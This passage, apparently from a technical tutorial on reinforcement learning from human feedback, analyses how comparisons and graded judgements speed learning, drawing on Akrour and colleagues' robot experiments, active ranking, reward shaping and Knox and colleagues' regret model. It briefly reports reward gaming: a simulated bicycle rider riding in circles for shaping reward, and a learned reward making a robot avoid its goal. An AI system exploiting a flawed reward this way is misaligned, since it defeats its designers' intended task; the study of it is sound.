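| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 74 |
| 5 | about 486,000 |
| 6 | about 4.4 million |

A prior that is wrong about six of the 20 choices is worse than no prior, since a learner that guesses blindly needs only about 1.05 million attempts. If the learner is told only "bad", it can't tell which part of its prior is wrong.

Even a very small demonstration can help. At first, Andrychowicz and colleagues could train the arm to lift a box only by recording one state in which it already held the box and starting half of the training attempts from there. They later found this unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air, which gave the learner some easier targets to practise on.

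*Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) combines demonstrations with experience from earlier tasks, for problems in which the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. A robot can learn from earlier experience how its actions change its situation, and from a demonstration which situations are worth reaching. Pretraining, in which a system first learns from a large body of other material, can also supply a prior, as it does for language models.

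A demonstration requires someone who can at least come close to performing the task. Akrour and colleagues warned in 2011 that people's demonstrations are rarely optimal, especially when the person and the robot sense and move differently. When nobody can demonstrate the task, as in swarm robotics, a prior has to come from another source, such as the robot's experience of other tasks.

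## Telling bad from very bad

A good log or a demonstration can make up for coarse answers from the judge, but the judge can also give finer answers by saying which of two failures is less bad. A code of 20 binary digits, known only to the judge, shows how many guesses this can save. If the judge says only whether a proposed code is exactly right, the learner needs about 524,000 guesses on average, as it did with the 20 left-or-right choices.

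### Three judges for one code

Now suppose the judge compares two codes and prefers the one with more correct digits. The learner starts with any code, changes the first digit and asks whether the new version is better or worse. It keeps the change if the answer is "better", undoes it if the answer is "worse", and then moves on to the next digit. If the correct code is 1011 and the first guess is 0000, the learner tries 1000 (better), 1100 (worse), 1010 (better) and 1011 (better). A 20-digit code takes 20 comparisons.

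Two codes that differ in one digit can't tie, and both answers are equally likely before each comparison. Each answer therefore provides one bit of information and halves the list of possible codes, whereas the first exact-match label provided about 0.00002 bits.

The learner can work out the target without seeing a good code. It can compare its first guess with each of the 20 codes that differ from it in one digit, without keeping any of the changes. The first guess usually has about ten wrong digits, so these codes are all poor, but the comparisons still show which of its digits are right because each digit counts separately towards the judge's preference.

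A third judge also compares codes, but treats all wrong codes as equally bad, so it answers "tie" until one of the two is the target. The learner again needs about 524,000 guesses.

A judge doesn't have to rank every failure to be useful. Suppose the judge sees all codes with fewer than 15 correct digits as equally bad, but can tell better codes apart from these and from each other. The learner can guess at random until the judge rates one guess above the others, and then change one digit at a time. About one random guess in 48 has at least 15 correct digits. The next table shows how long the random guessing takes when the judge's threshold is higher.

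| Correct digits a code needs before the judge notices differences | Random guesses until the first such code |
|---|---|
| 15 | 48 |
| 17 | 776 |
| 18 | 4,970 |
| 19 | 49,932 |
| 20 (exact match only) | 1,048,576 |

In every row but the last, the learner then needs up to 20 more comparisons. A judge who can recognise a code with two mistakes as a near miss makes the random search about 200 times shorter.

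### One step better at a time

The code-breaking learner changes one digit at a time in a fixed order. Akrour and colleagues proved in 2011 that a learner making random changes can also succeed. Their proof uses RiverSwim, the row of N states in which the robot has to reach the right end. A policy is a list of left-or-right choices, so the hidden code is "right" in every state. The judge prefers the run that gets farther.

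This judge helps less than one who counts correct digits, because changing the robot's choice in a state beyond the one where it turns back has no visible effect.

The learner copies its best policy so far and flips each of the N choices with probability 1/N. The copy gets farther if it has the opposite choice in the state where the robot turned back and the same choices in all earlier states. The probability of this is at least

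(1/N) × (1 − 1/N)^(N−1) > 1/(eN)

where e is about 2.718. On average, the learner therefore needs at most eN candidates to find an improvement. It needs at most N improvements, which gives a total of at most eN² candidates. For 20 states, that is about 1,090 . A learner that draws policies uniformly at random needs 524,288 on average.

The other half of the proof shows that the learner will pick the improved policy once it has generated it, even though it has to choose before the judge has seen the new run. Suppose the judge has seen one run that turned back in state 3 and another that turned back in state 7, and preferred the second. The learner gives states 4 to 7 a weight of 1/4 each and all other states a weight of zero, so the two runs have utilities of 0 and 1. A run that turns back in state 8 also has a utility of 1, since the learner has no evidence yet that state 8 is worth anything.

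A term for novelty breaks the tie. It equals −1 for any run the judge has already seen and −0.80 for the run that reaches state 8, so the new run scores higher. The learner must give novelty a small enough weight, though, or it could prefer an unfamiliar run that turns back in state 5, which has a utility of only 0.5.

The judge doesn't have to watch all 1,090 candidates. In the maze experiment, the learner tried 70 candidates for each run it showed. If the learner made 70 independent copies per round in RiverSwim, one or more would be an improvement in at least 73% of rounds, and the judge would watch fewer than 30 runs on average.

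A learner that can produce any of the 20 behaviours on demand needs only 10.5 good-or-bad labels for the same problem, as calculated earlier. The learner in the proof lacks this control. It makes blind changes to a policy, and the comparisons determine which policy it changes next.

### Choosing what to compare

The code-breaking learner knew in advance that the judge counts correct digits, but a robot usually has to learn what makes one failed run better than another. The APRIL system, which Akrour and colleagues presented in 2012, does this by keeping track of every utility function that fits the answers so far.

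A utility here is a list of weights, as it was for the docking robot. If the judge prefers one run to another, the learner discards all the lists that rank them the other way round. W is the set of lists that remain. A new run x splits W into W⁺, whose lists rank x above the best run so far, b, and W⁻, whose lists do not. After the judge compares x with b, the learner keeps only one of the two parts.

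In the earlier example of a bold and a cautious candidate, the learner averaged the value of the better of two runs. The expected utility of selection takes the same average over all of W:

EUS(x) = average over all w in W of max(U_w(x), U_w(b))

U_w(x) is the utility of run x under the weights w. The same quantity can be written in terms of the split:

EUS(x) = p⁺ × (average of U_w(x) over W⁺) + p⁻ × (average of U_w(b) over W⁻)

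where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the two parts. The learner looks for the policy whose runs have the highest EUS.

With the hidden code, W starts as all 1,048,576 possible codes, and the utility of a guess is its number of correct digits. The first guess has ten correct digits on average. If the learner changes one digit, the new guess has one more correct digit under half of the codes in W and one fewer under the other half. The better of the two guesses has 10.5 correct digits on average, so the EUS is 10.5. If the learner changes all 20 digits, the EUS is 11.76, because the two guesses' numbers of correct digits often differ by several and the learner keeps the better guess. The rule counts immediate gain as well as information, so it selects the bigger change first.

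If the judge sees all wrong codes as equally bad, the utility is 1 for the target and 0 for everything else. Every untried code then has the same EUS, 1 divided by the number of codes left, so the rule gives the learner no reason to try one before another.

A robot's weights can take any value, so a computer can't average over all of them exactly. APRIL replaces each part of W with a single list of weights near its middle, and estimates the probability of each part from how much room the answers leave for it. In an artificial test with 1,000 possible choices, this approximation came close to an estimate of the EUS that takes more computation. Its advantage over choosing at random shrank as the number of weights rose from 10 to 100.

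Akrour and colleagues averaged the mountain-car and cancer-treatment results over 101 runs. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in seven rounds for the car and two for the patient, while APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to catch up. CMA-ES, a general-purpose evolutionary search method, had not caught up on either problem by the end of the test.

In both problems, the program acting as judge could rank poor results. For the mountain car, it preferred the run that reached the top sooner or, if neither did, the one that got closer at any point. For the cancer patient, it added up tumour size and drug toxicity after 12 months and preferred the lower total, with no line between success and failure. Akrour and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with a judge that treated all failures alike, so the results show that about 15 graded answers can be enough, but not how much the grading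 contributed.

The 2013 docking robot provides some evidence from training with a human judge. Akrour and colleagues trained it five times, and each time five answers were enough for it to find a policy that reached the target. They considered the task easy, because the robot could reach the target without losing sight of it.

During training, the learner's weights for some states between the start and the target rose and then fell. While the best run so far had stayed near the start, getting halfway was an improvement, so the judge's answers raised the weights of the halfway states. This ranking of failures gave the learner a direction before any run had reached the target. Once a run had reached it, stopping halfway was worse than the best run so far, and the judge's answers lowered those weights again.

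### How many comparisons are enough

Sorting n objects generally takes about n log₂ n comparisons. There are so many possible orders of 100 objects that a learner needs at least 525 yes-or-no answers to identify the right one. Jamieson and Nowak (2011) showed in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* that far fewer comparisons are enough if the objects are related in a known way.

They assume that each object is a point in d-dimensional space and that the judge prefers whichever object is closer to some ideal point. The learner knows the positions of all the objects but not the ideal point. With 100 objects in a plane, only about 12 million rankings are possible, and 24 yes-or-no answers could in principle tell them apart.

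Jamieson and Nowak's method takes the objects in random order and compares each one with those before it. The judge answers only the questions whose answers don't already follow from earlier answers and the known positions. After the first few objects, nearly all answers do follow. On average, the number of questions grows in proportion to d × log n, and in simulations with 100 points it was never more than twice the theoretical minimum.

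The learner must choose its questions as it goes. If it picks pairs at random, it needs almost all 4,950 of them to be sure of the order. Jamieson and Nowak compare a good learner to an optician, who can find the right lenses among millions of prescriptions by repeatedly asking "better or worse?". The optician knows how prescriptions are related and can use this to choose the next pair of lenses.

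The result assumes there are no ties, and its basic version also assumes the judge never makes a mistake. The result also describes the average case. Even in a plane, an unlucky arrangement of points can force the learner to ask n − 1 questions or more.

Jamieson and Nowak also tested a version that tolerates mistakes, using people's ratings of how similar 100 audio signals were. When the learner placed the signals in a plane, it recovered much of the order from about 14.5% of the possible questions, disagreeing with people's ratings on 31% of pairs. Some of this disagreement was unavoidable because the ratings didn't fit the plane exactly. Even an order computed directly from the signals' positions disagreed on 23% of pairs.

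*Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) studies learners that can ask for both good-or-bad labels and comparisons. In its setup, every example has a hidden score and is good if that score is above zero. A label shows whether an example's score is above zero, and a comparison shows which of two examples has the higher score.

The hidden code fits this description. If a code's score is its number of correct digits minus 19.5, only the target has a positive score. Unlike labels alone, comparisons provide information about the wrong codes' scores.

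Suppose more generally that the examples are all strings of N binary digits, and that the score is a weighted sum of the digits plus a constant. In the worst case, a learner with only labels must ask about all 2ᴺ strings to know which are good. Kane and colleagues proved that if the learner can also ask for comparisons, the number of questions grows roughly as N². For 20 digits, N² is 400, while 2ᴺ is over a million. The N² figure leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. It also counts only questions, and Kane and colleagues left open whether a computer could work out the labels in a reasonable time.

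The simple code needs only 20 comparisons because the learner knows that every digit counts equally. The N² bound covers judges who care more about some digits than others.

Comparisons can also be useless for finding the good example. Kane and colleagues constructed a set of examples in which at most one is good and the scores are in the same order whichever one it is. The learner can predict the answer to every comparison, so it needs a number of questions proportional to the number of examples, as it would with labels alone.

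They separate the two situations with the *inference dimension*, the smallest number k such that, in any group of k examples, the learner can deduce at least one label from the answers about the others. If k is finite, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. If there is no such k, some cases require far more questions. A follow-up paper, *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020), uses an average-case version of the measure to show that a learner sometimes needs few questions on randomly drawn examples even when the worst case requires many.

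### A slope made of pass-or-fail trials

Repeated pass-or-fail trials can produce a graded ranking without finer judgements. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation overcame the needle-in-a-haystack problem this way, using organisms whose genes left some of their 20 connections open to learning.

Suppose every organism gets 1,000 tries. An organism with all 20 connections open has a 0.1% chance of finding the good network. With five connections correctly fixed and 15 open, the chance is 3%, and with ten correctly fixed it is 62%. An organism with 15 correctly fixed is almost certain to succeed. Each try still either succeeds or fails, but incomplete solutions can be ranked by their chance of success within a lifetime. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, describes this as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

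The slope doesn't extend to organisms with even one connection fixed wrongly, because they can never find the good network, however many of their other connections are right. It also levels off near the top. Hinton and Nowlan observed very little evolutionary pressure to fix the last few connections, because organisms could learn them in a few tries anyway.

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution needed far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms. However, each try is a guess at the whole network that is either exactly right or wrong, so the minimum that Droste and colleagues proved, about 524,000 guesses on average, still applies to the number of tries. Evolution gains because a try takes much less time and energy than producing a new organism, but a human who had to judge every try would gain nothing.

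Hinton and Nowlan assume that the organism in their simulation can recognise the good network when it finds it, and that it then stops changing the settings. A robot that could recognise its own successes wouldn't need a human to label them.

### When the order leads somewhere else

Ranking failures helps the learner only if moving up the ranking leads to the target. If the learner makes small changes and keeps the better version, some small change must be able to improve each failure, and successive improvements must end at the target. If a random change is an improvement with probability at least p, and the judge distinguishes L levels between the worst behaviour and the target, the learner needs to try at most L/p changes on average.

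RiverSwim has N levels and p is at least 1/(eN), so the bound is eN². For the hidden code, a learner that starts with ten wrong digits and changes digits at random, rather than in order, finds the target after about 59 comparisons. If the judge rates all failures as equally bad, p is zero almost everywhere and the formula gives no useful bound.

The differences must also be large enough for the judge to notice. In the simulated grid in Akrour and colleagues' 2013 workshop paper, the judge valued time at the goal at 1, and the value halved with each step away, down to 1/256 in the farthest corner. Moving to higher-valued states leads straight to the goal, but the farthest states are almost equally bad. By the paper's formula for the judge's mistakes, even its most reliable judge would choose correctly only about 53% of the time between a run spent entirely in the farthest corner and one spent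 entirely a step closer. That judge would never make a mistake when comparing time at the goal with time one step away.

An order can also lead the learner away from the target. Suppose the judge prefers codes with fewer correct digits, except that the exact target beats everything. After 20 comparisons, the learner that changes one digit at a time will have a code that is wrong in every place. Any single change would make that code look worse to the judge, so the learner keeps it.

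This judge's answers still contain all the information the learner needs. If the learner knew about the judge's odd preference, it could flip every digit to get the target. The trap function described earlier doesn't allow this, because its order depends on the number of ones and is the same for almost every pair of codes whatever the target is. An order that depends on the target can be useful even if it leads away from the target, provided the learner knows how to interpret it.

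Mazes can mislead a learner in a similar way. A dead end may be just across a wall from the exit, while the correct route first leads away from the exit. A judge who ranks failed runs by straight-line distance to the exit will prefer the dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, call such tasks *deceptive*. In their simulated mazes, novelty search did better than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit.

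This work inspired a 2011 maze experiment by Akrour and colleagues, but there novelty search did worse than following a judge who ranked failures by closeness. One possible reason is that the two studies measured novelty differently. Lehman and Stanley compared where robots ended up, while Akrour and colleagues compared sensor and motor readings, which looked alike in many parts of the maze. The maze Akrour and colleagues used may also have been less deceptive. Whether closeness is a good guide in a maze therefore depends on where the walls are.

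How the judge scores a run matters too. The mountain car's engine is too weak to take it straight up, so the car has to back up the opposite slope first to gain speed. A judge who scored every movement separately, and preferred movements towards the top, would discourage this. The program in the APRIL test judged each run by the closest the car came to the top, so a run that first went backwards and then climbed higher counted as better.

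Scoring progress step by step caused a well-known failure in reinforcement learning. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used *shaping*, which means giving extra rewards for progress along the way. At first they rewarded the rider for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

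Suppose the goal is 100 metres away and the rider gets one point for every metre it moves closer but loses none for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 100 points. A lap that takes the rider 10 metres closer and 10 metres back earns 10 points, so 11 laps earn more than finishing the task.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is meant to be higher in more promising states. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

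F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. If γ is 1, the extra rewards over a run of T steps add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The middle terms cancel, so the total depends only on where the run starts and ends. A lap that returns to its starting point therefore earns nothing. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. A rider that gained 10 points by moving towards the goal would then lose them on the way back.

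With a discount factor below 1, the discounted extra rewards of an endless run add up to −Φ(s₀). This is the same for every policy that starts in the same state, so the extra reward can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if an extra reward doesn't have this form, there is some task in which it makes a different policy look best.

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the best, but not that the learner will find it quickly. In a deceptive maze, a potential based on straight-line distance can still attract the learner to a dead end next to the exit. The learner may take a long time to leave, because every route out begins with a loss.

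The theorem also assumes that the task already has a correct reward and that the designer only adds hints to it. A learner that relies on comparisons has only the judge's ranking, so a mistake in that ranking can change which behaviour it treats as best. For example, a judge who gives the bicycle rider credit for every approach to the goal would still teach it to ride in circles. Ranking whole runs by how close the rider came to the goal would avoid this, because a second lap brings it no closer than the first.

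## Reaching a goal, staying in it, and exploring too much

A judge who ranks failures well can lead a robot to its goal, but the robot still has to act correctly once it gets there. Akrour and colleagues' second lesson, about distinguishing good behaviour from very good behaviour, concerns this stage of training.

### How much exploration is too much

A learner explores when it tries a behaviour whose value it doesn't know. Until its first success, it has to explore. After that, an untried behaviour may still be worth showing to the judge if it could be enough of an improvement to justify the judge's time. A learner over-explores when it keeps trying new behaviours that don't meet this condition.

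Over-exploration looks much like a failure to find the goal, since the robot is still wandering after many answers. The log records whether it has ever succeeded. The policy the learner shows during training is also not always the one it would return if training stopped. In their workshop paper, Akrour and colleagues specify that a learner told to stop returns the policy with the highest expected utility, regardless of what it was about to show next. A robot can therefore wander during training and still return a policy that goes to the goal and stays there. In that case over-exploration only wastes the judge's answers, but it does more harm if the final policy wanders too.

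A learner can also explore too much by requesting judgements on the wrong runs. Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, a set of lecture slides, discusses learners that request judgements on the runs where their current guesses differ most. Such a learner might have found that the judge wants the robot at the target, but not which of two far corners the judge dislikes more. Showing the judge runs to both corners would settle this without improving the policy. Akrour calls this method "too explorative", because a learner can satisfy the judge's preferences without modelling them perfectly. He describes a later method that requests judgements only on the learner's most recent runs and performs better, but he wonders whether people would find such runs hard to rank.

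### Five answers for the docking robot

The docking robot needed at most five answers to reach the target in each of its five training sessions. Akrour and colleagues also tracked how often the learner's current best policy put the robot in the goal state.

The average then dropped at the sixth answer. The logs showed that in one of the five training sessions the human judge had made a mistake, preferring a run that spent much less time in the goal state. The weight for "nothing in sight" rose above all the others, and for a while the learner's best policy was one that lost sight of the target. It recovered one round later. (The paper places the mistake at the third answer and the drop in the average at the sixth, and doesn't explain the gap.)

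The judge's answer counts as a mistake only because the judge wanted the robot to stay at the target. Akrour and colleagues write on a poster about the experiment that the expert wants the robot to come close enough to the target "and stop". A judge who cared only about how soon the robot arrived might have given the same answer on purpose.

### Sixty answers on the grid

The other 2013 experiment used such a judge. A simulated robot moved on a grid of 25 squares, each a state. It could go up, down, left or right, or stay put, and each attempted move had a 50% chance of failing and leaving the robot where it was. A run lasted 300 steps. The judge was a program that compared two runs and preferred the one that reached the goal sooner. If neither reached it, the program preferred the one that came closer at any point.

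Akrour and colleagues repeated the training 41 times. After 60 answers each, ten times as many as the docking robot needed, only 75% of the sessions had produced the target behaviour.

They also mapped where the robot spent its time. In the first 15 rounds, it mostly stayed near the start. In rounds 16 to 30, it went farther and spent more time in the corner near the goal, as it should. In the last 30 rounds, it spread out over the grid again, which Akrour and colleagues call over-exploration.

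The maps are averages over all the training sessions, so they don't show whether the late roaming came from learners that had already found the goal or from the quarter that never produced the target behaviour. Roaming counts as over-exploration here only if the learner had already found the goal.

### Why an early arrival can lower the value of the goal

The judge ranked runs by arrival time. The learner assumed that the judge ranked them by a weighted sum of the time spent in each state, with later steps counting for less. These two methods can order the same pair of runs differently.

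The following example doesn't come from the paper. It uses a discount factor of 0.95, the value that Akrour and colleagues give for the docking robot and for a later version of the grid. Being in a state at step h then counts as 0.95ʰ, and the weights of the 300 steps in a run add up to 20.

Run A reaches the goal at step 10 and stays there. Its discounted time in the goal is

0.95¹⁰ + 0.95¹¹ + … + 0.95²⁹⁹ ≈ 11.97

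Run B reaches the goal at step 9 and leaves at once, so its discounted time in the goal is 0.95⁹, or about 0.63.

The judge prefers B, because it arrived one step earlier. To keep the example simple, suppose that all the other states share one weight, c, and that the goal has weight g. The learner then takes the judge's answer to mean that

0.63g + 19.37c > 11.97g + 8.03c

which simplifies to g < c. From a judge who wants the robot to reach the goal quickly, the learner has concluded that the goal is worth less than anywhere else.

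If the other states can have different weights, the learner can also explain the answer by giving a high weight to one of the states that B visited after leaving the goal. This is just as misleading, because that weight favours sending the robot there.

The judge and the learner disagree when a run reaches the goal early and leaves soon afterwards. If B had arrived at step 9 and stayed, its discounted time in the goal would have been 12.60, and both would have ranked it above A. Even a stay of 59 steps would have been enough.

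The learner also allows for mistakes by the judge, so a single answer has less effect. Suppose it describes each run by shares of discounted time, with A spending 0.60 of its time in the goal and B 0.03. Suppose also that M, the advantage beyond which the judge never errs, is 0.5, as it was for the docking robot. The judge then had a 15% chance of preferring B under a guess that values the goal 0.3 above the other states, and an 85% chance under a guess that values it 0.3 below them. The judge's preference for B therefore favours the wrong guess by nearly six to one, though later answers could still reverse this.

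The learner allows for the judge's mistakes only up to a difference of M. Under a guess that puts all its weight on the goal, A is better than B by 0.57, which is more than M. If that guess were right, the judge could not have preferred B even by mistake, so the learner rules it out.

### How one lucky run can keep misleading the learner

In the docking experiment, the learner recovered after one bad answer. On the grid, it could receive many bad answers, because it compares each new run with the best one so far. If B is the best so far, every later run that stays in the goal but arrives after step 9 is judged worse than B. Three answers like the one in the example would favour the wrong guess by about 200 to one.

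The first run to reach the goal will quite likely pass through it without stopping. At that point the learner has no evidence that the goal is worth anything, so it has no particular reason to choose a policy that stays there.

The record may then be hard for later runs to beat, because arrival times depend partly on luck. In the workshop version of the grid, the robot starts in the centre and the goal is a corner, four moves away. If the earlier grid had the same layout, even the best policy would take eight steps on average, since half of all moves fail. Suppose the robot gets lucky in one run, reaches the goal in five steps and then wanders off. A robot following the best policy would, on average, beat that time only once in 16 attempts and equal it twice. In the other 13, the judge would prefer the earlier run, even though the robot left the goal.

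Runs that arrive late cause a different problem. The judge prefers a run that first reaches the goal at step 150 to any run that never reaches it. But with discounting, the learner values even a stay from step 150 to the end at only 0.009 out of 20. This difference is hardly enough to account for the judge's preference, so the learner will attribute that preference to some other difference between the two runs.

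### Which successes the judge should prefer

Akrour and colleagues tentatively attribute the roaming to the way the judge ranked the runs. They propose that the judge should prefer runs that stay longer in the goal, and they base their second lesson on this proposal.

The judge on the grid could separate two successes that were a single step apart, so it was not too coarse. If their interpretation is right, the problem was that it graded successes by speed while the learner was counting time. Finer grading can cause over-exploration or limit it, depending on whether it grades the right feature.

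The next table shows how three judges would compare runs A and B, and what the learner would conclude if all the other states share one weight.

| What the judge looks at | Verdict on A and B | Learner's conclusion about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Time of first arrival | B is better | Worth less than other states |
| Whether the robot touched the goal | Tie | Worth the same as other states |
| Time spent in the goal | A is better | Worth more than other states |

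A judge who rates successes by arrival time therefore misleads this learner more than a judge who rates both successes the same. Distinguishing good from very good helps only if the judge and the learner use the same standard for "very good".

### Other explanations for the failures on the grid

Only 75% of the training sessions succeeded. Akrour and colleagues attribute this to the learner's fixed set of random guesses about the weights, known as *particles*, rather than to the judge. They report that the set was too small and that confidence in most guesses fell too steeply.

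More states make this worse. The docking robot's learner drew 50,000 guesses at random from all lists of 16 weights whose squares add up to 1. About 270 of these would give the goal a weight above 0.6. With 25 weights, as on the grid, only about 30 out of 50,000 would. If a few misleading answers eliminate those 30, the learner can only choose among poor guesses, whatever later answers it gets.

A shortage of particles could also make the robot roam, because a learner with only poor guesses left will send the robot to the wrong places. The two causes can combine, since misleading answers eliminate good guesses faster.

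To separate the two suspected causes, one could train four learners, pairing each judge (one preferring early arrival, the other a long stay) with one learner that gets fresh guesses and one that doesn't. Akrour and colleagues report only two of these combinations. In the workshop paper, the judge ranks runs by a hidden value for each state, so time at the goal counts, and the learner draws new guesses whenever too few of the old ones still matter. That learner did well when the judge was reliable, but the experiment changed both suspected causes at once. It also measured the policy's true utility instead of visits to the goal, so its results can't be compared directly with the 75%.

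In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) again used hidden state values on a 25-state grid. They considered the learner slow because it needed 30 answers to reach the target behaviour. As a further explanation for the slowness, they suggested that a list of times spent in each state doesn't show which states are next to each other. If the judge likes a run that gets close to the goal, the learner can raise the weights of the states in that run, but it has no reason to raise the weight of the state one step farther on.

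The 2014 paper also includes two tasks in which success means keeping something going. In *cart-pole*, a cart has to move back and forth to balance a pole. The judge preferred whichever run lasted longest, and the learner's description of a run included how much time the pole spent close to upright. The learner needed two answers on average. On a simulated bicycle, where the judge valued staying upright throughout the ride, it needed about 15. These results fit the idea that learning is easier when the judge ranks runs by something the learner measures, but they are weak evidence for it because the tasks differ from the grid in many other ways. In particular, cart-pole had nine weights to learn instead of 25.

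The explanation based on arrival and staying is therefore plausible. The arithmetic shows that the mismatch could mislead the learner, and a single answer of this kind did mislead the docking robot. It is unknown how much of the roaming the mismatch caused.

### When every success is simply "good"

A judge may rate all successes equally. Touching the goal is then as good as staying in it, and both are better than never reaching it.

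The learner in these papers cannot represent such a judge. Let F be a run that never reaches the goal. If the judge rates B above F, then 0.63 units of time in the goal are worth more than the same time elsewhere, so g > c. If the judge rates A and B equally, then g = c. No pair of weights satisfies both conditions, so the learner treats some of the judge's answers as mistakes.

The tie strongly affects the credibility of a guess that values the goal 0.3 above the other states, relative to a guess that values all states equally. With the same shares of time and the same M as before, the judge's preference for B over F raises this relative credibility by only 9%, because B spent so little time in the goal. When the judge then calls A and B a tie, the relative credibility halves to 0.55. If the robot shows A before B, it ends up at 0.86. In both cases, two truthful answers have made the guess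 that the goal is special less credible.

Rating all successes as equal does no harm when the robot can't leave the goal or has no time to. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues taught Nao, a small humanoid robot, to reach a target posture such as a raised hand. Each run lasted ten actions. In the version with 20 states, the quickest way to the target also took ten actions, so the robot could arrive only at the end of a run, and a judge had no longer stays to prefer. The learner needed 24 answers.

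### Knowing when to stop

Ties are also harmless if the learner stops at its first success and keeps the policy that produced it. Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide when they can't examine every option, called this *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that is good enough.

Whether a learner should keep exploring after a success depends on how much the successes differ in value and how much of the judge's time another trial takes. Suppose that every further trial is a success, with a value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and that each trial takes judging time worth 0.02. If the best value so far is x, one more trial improves on it by (1 − x)²/2 on average. This equals 0.02 when x is 0.8, so a learner that can rank its successes should continue until it finds one worth more than 0.8. On average, it will need five trials and reach a value of 0.9, or 0.8 after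 subtracting the value of the judge's time.

A learner that hears only "good" can't tell which success is best. Another success is as likely to be worse as better, so the learner gains nothing by continuing and should stop after the first. In this case, being unable to rank successes greatly reduces its average net reward, to 0.48.

If all successes are worth between 0.9 and 1, the learner that can rank them gets a net value of about 0.94, while the one that stops at the first success gets 0.93. Ranking adds only about 0.01, so when successes are this close in value, the judge may as well call them all "good".

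The docking robot must stay at the target for the robots to connect, so staying there is worth far more than just touching it. A judge could still use good-or-bad labels if "good" meant "reached the target and stopped". This stricter standard would make successes rarer, which would bring the learner closer to the needle-in-a-haystack problem.

The learners in these papers don't decide when to stop. Their selection rule counts the best run so far as a fallback, so showing another run never scores worse than showing none. The rule also doesn't account for the judge's time. In *Programming by Feedback*, the loop continues until the user ends it. The learner then generates a solution from its estimate of the user's preferences, so a user who stops after seeing a good run may not receive the policy that produced it. If ties have lowered the estimated value of the goal, the learner could return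 a policy that doesn't stay there.

Returning the accepted policy itself would avoid this, but on a grid where half of all moves fail, one good run may have been luck. A policy that succeeds half the time has only a 3% chance of passing five tests in a row, so repeating the accepted policy a few times before stopping is worthwhile. This isn't over-exploration, because the learner is checking a behaviour it already has.

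### Modelling what the judge ranks

The learner on the grid used a wrong model of the judge. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues examined the same kind of error in more recent systems. These systems usually show people short pieces of behaviour, called *segments*, instead of whole runs, and they assume that people prefer the segment with the higher *partial return*, the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead look at *regret*, how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best possible ones.

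Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent between them. If actions always have the same effect, regret is

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

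where V is the best total that the robot can still collect from a state. The robot starts at −5. After two steps towards the goal it is at −3, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away it is at −7, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Most people would prefer the first segment, as the regret model predicts.

The two models also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return, although it was a bad decision. For actions with uncertain results, Knox and colleagues define regret so that it depends on the decisions, not their outcomes. A judge using this definition would not penalise the robot on the grid for failed moves. Two runs that headed straight for the goal and stayed there would tie, whichever arrived first, and a lucky run that wandered off would rank below both.

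Judging only by outcomes can also leave out information the learner needs. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to lose 10 or win a prize. A judge who compares outcomes without error will rank winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action loses half a point on average if the prize is 9 and gains half a point if it is 11, so the learner cannot work out which action to take from these comparisons, however many it receives.

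A more serious failure can make a robot avoid its goal for ever. Adding the same constant to the reward for every step changes the partial returns of two equal-length segments by the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same. The learner therefore can't tell from the answers whether each step should lose or earn a point. If it learns a reward of +1 per step and the task ends at the goal, its best policy is to avoid the goal. Knox and colleagues report that this problem appeared dramatically in their experiments. It doesn't arise when every run has a fixed length, as in the 2013 experiments, because the robot can't earn more by delaying the end.

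To see which model fits real people better, Knox and colleagues taught online participants to drive a delivery van around a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most steps cost a dollar or two. The participants then compared pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

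The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average error score of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. It gave the participants' actual answers a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing, so its advantage was small.

The choice of model mattered more when there were fewer preferences to learn from. With about 180 or more preferences, learners using either model always found a nearly optimal policy. With between 18 and 90, the learner using regret found one more often than the learner using partial return. If anything, the comparison favoured partial return, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help it. Without those pairs, the learner using partial return did worse than a policy that acts at random.

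One weakness of regret as a model of judges in swarm robotics is that it assumes people can recognise the best decisions when they see them. Knox and colleagues admit that this is less true when people lack expertise. A judge who can see only whether a swarm is making progress is probably ranking outcomes.

We can't tell from the results for people which model would have suited the program on the grid, but we know that program's rule. It fits the partial-return model if each step before the first arrival at the goal subtracts a point and later steps subtract nothing, which gives A a total of −10 and B a total of −9. The learner couldn't represent this reward because it had only one fixed weight for each square, and a square's weight would have to be negative before the robot first reached the goal and zero afterwards.

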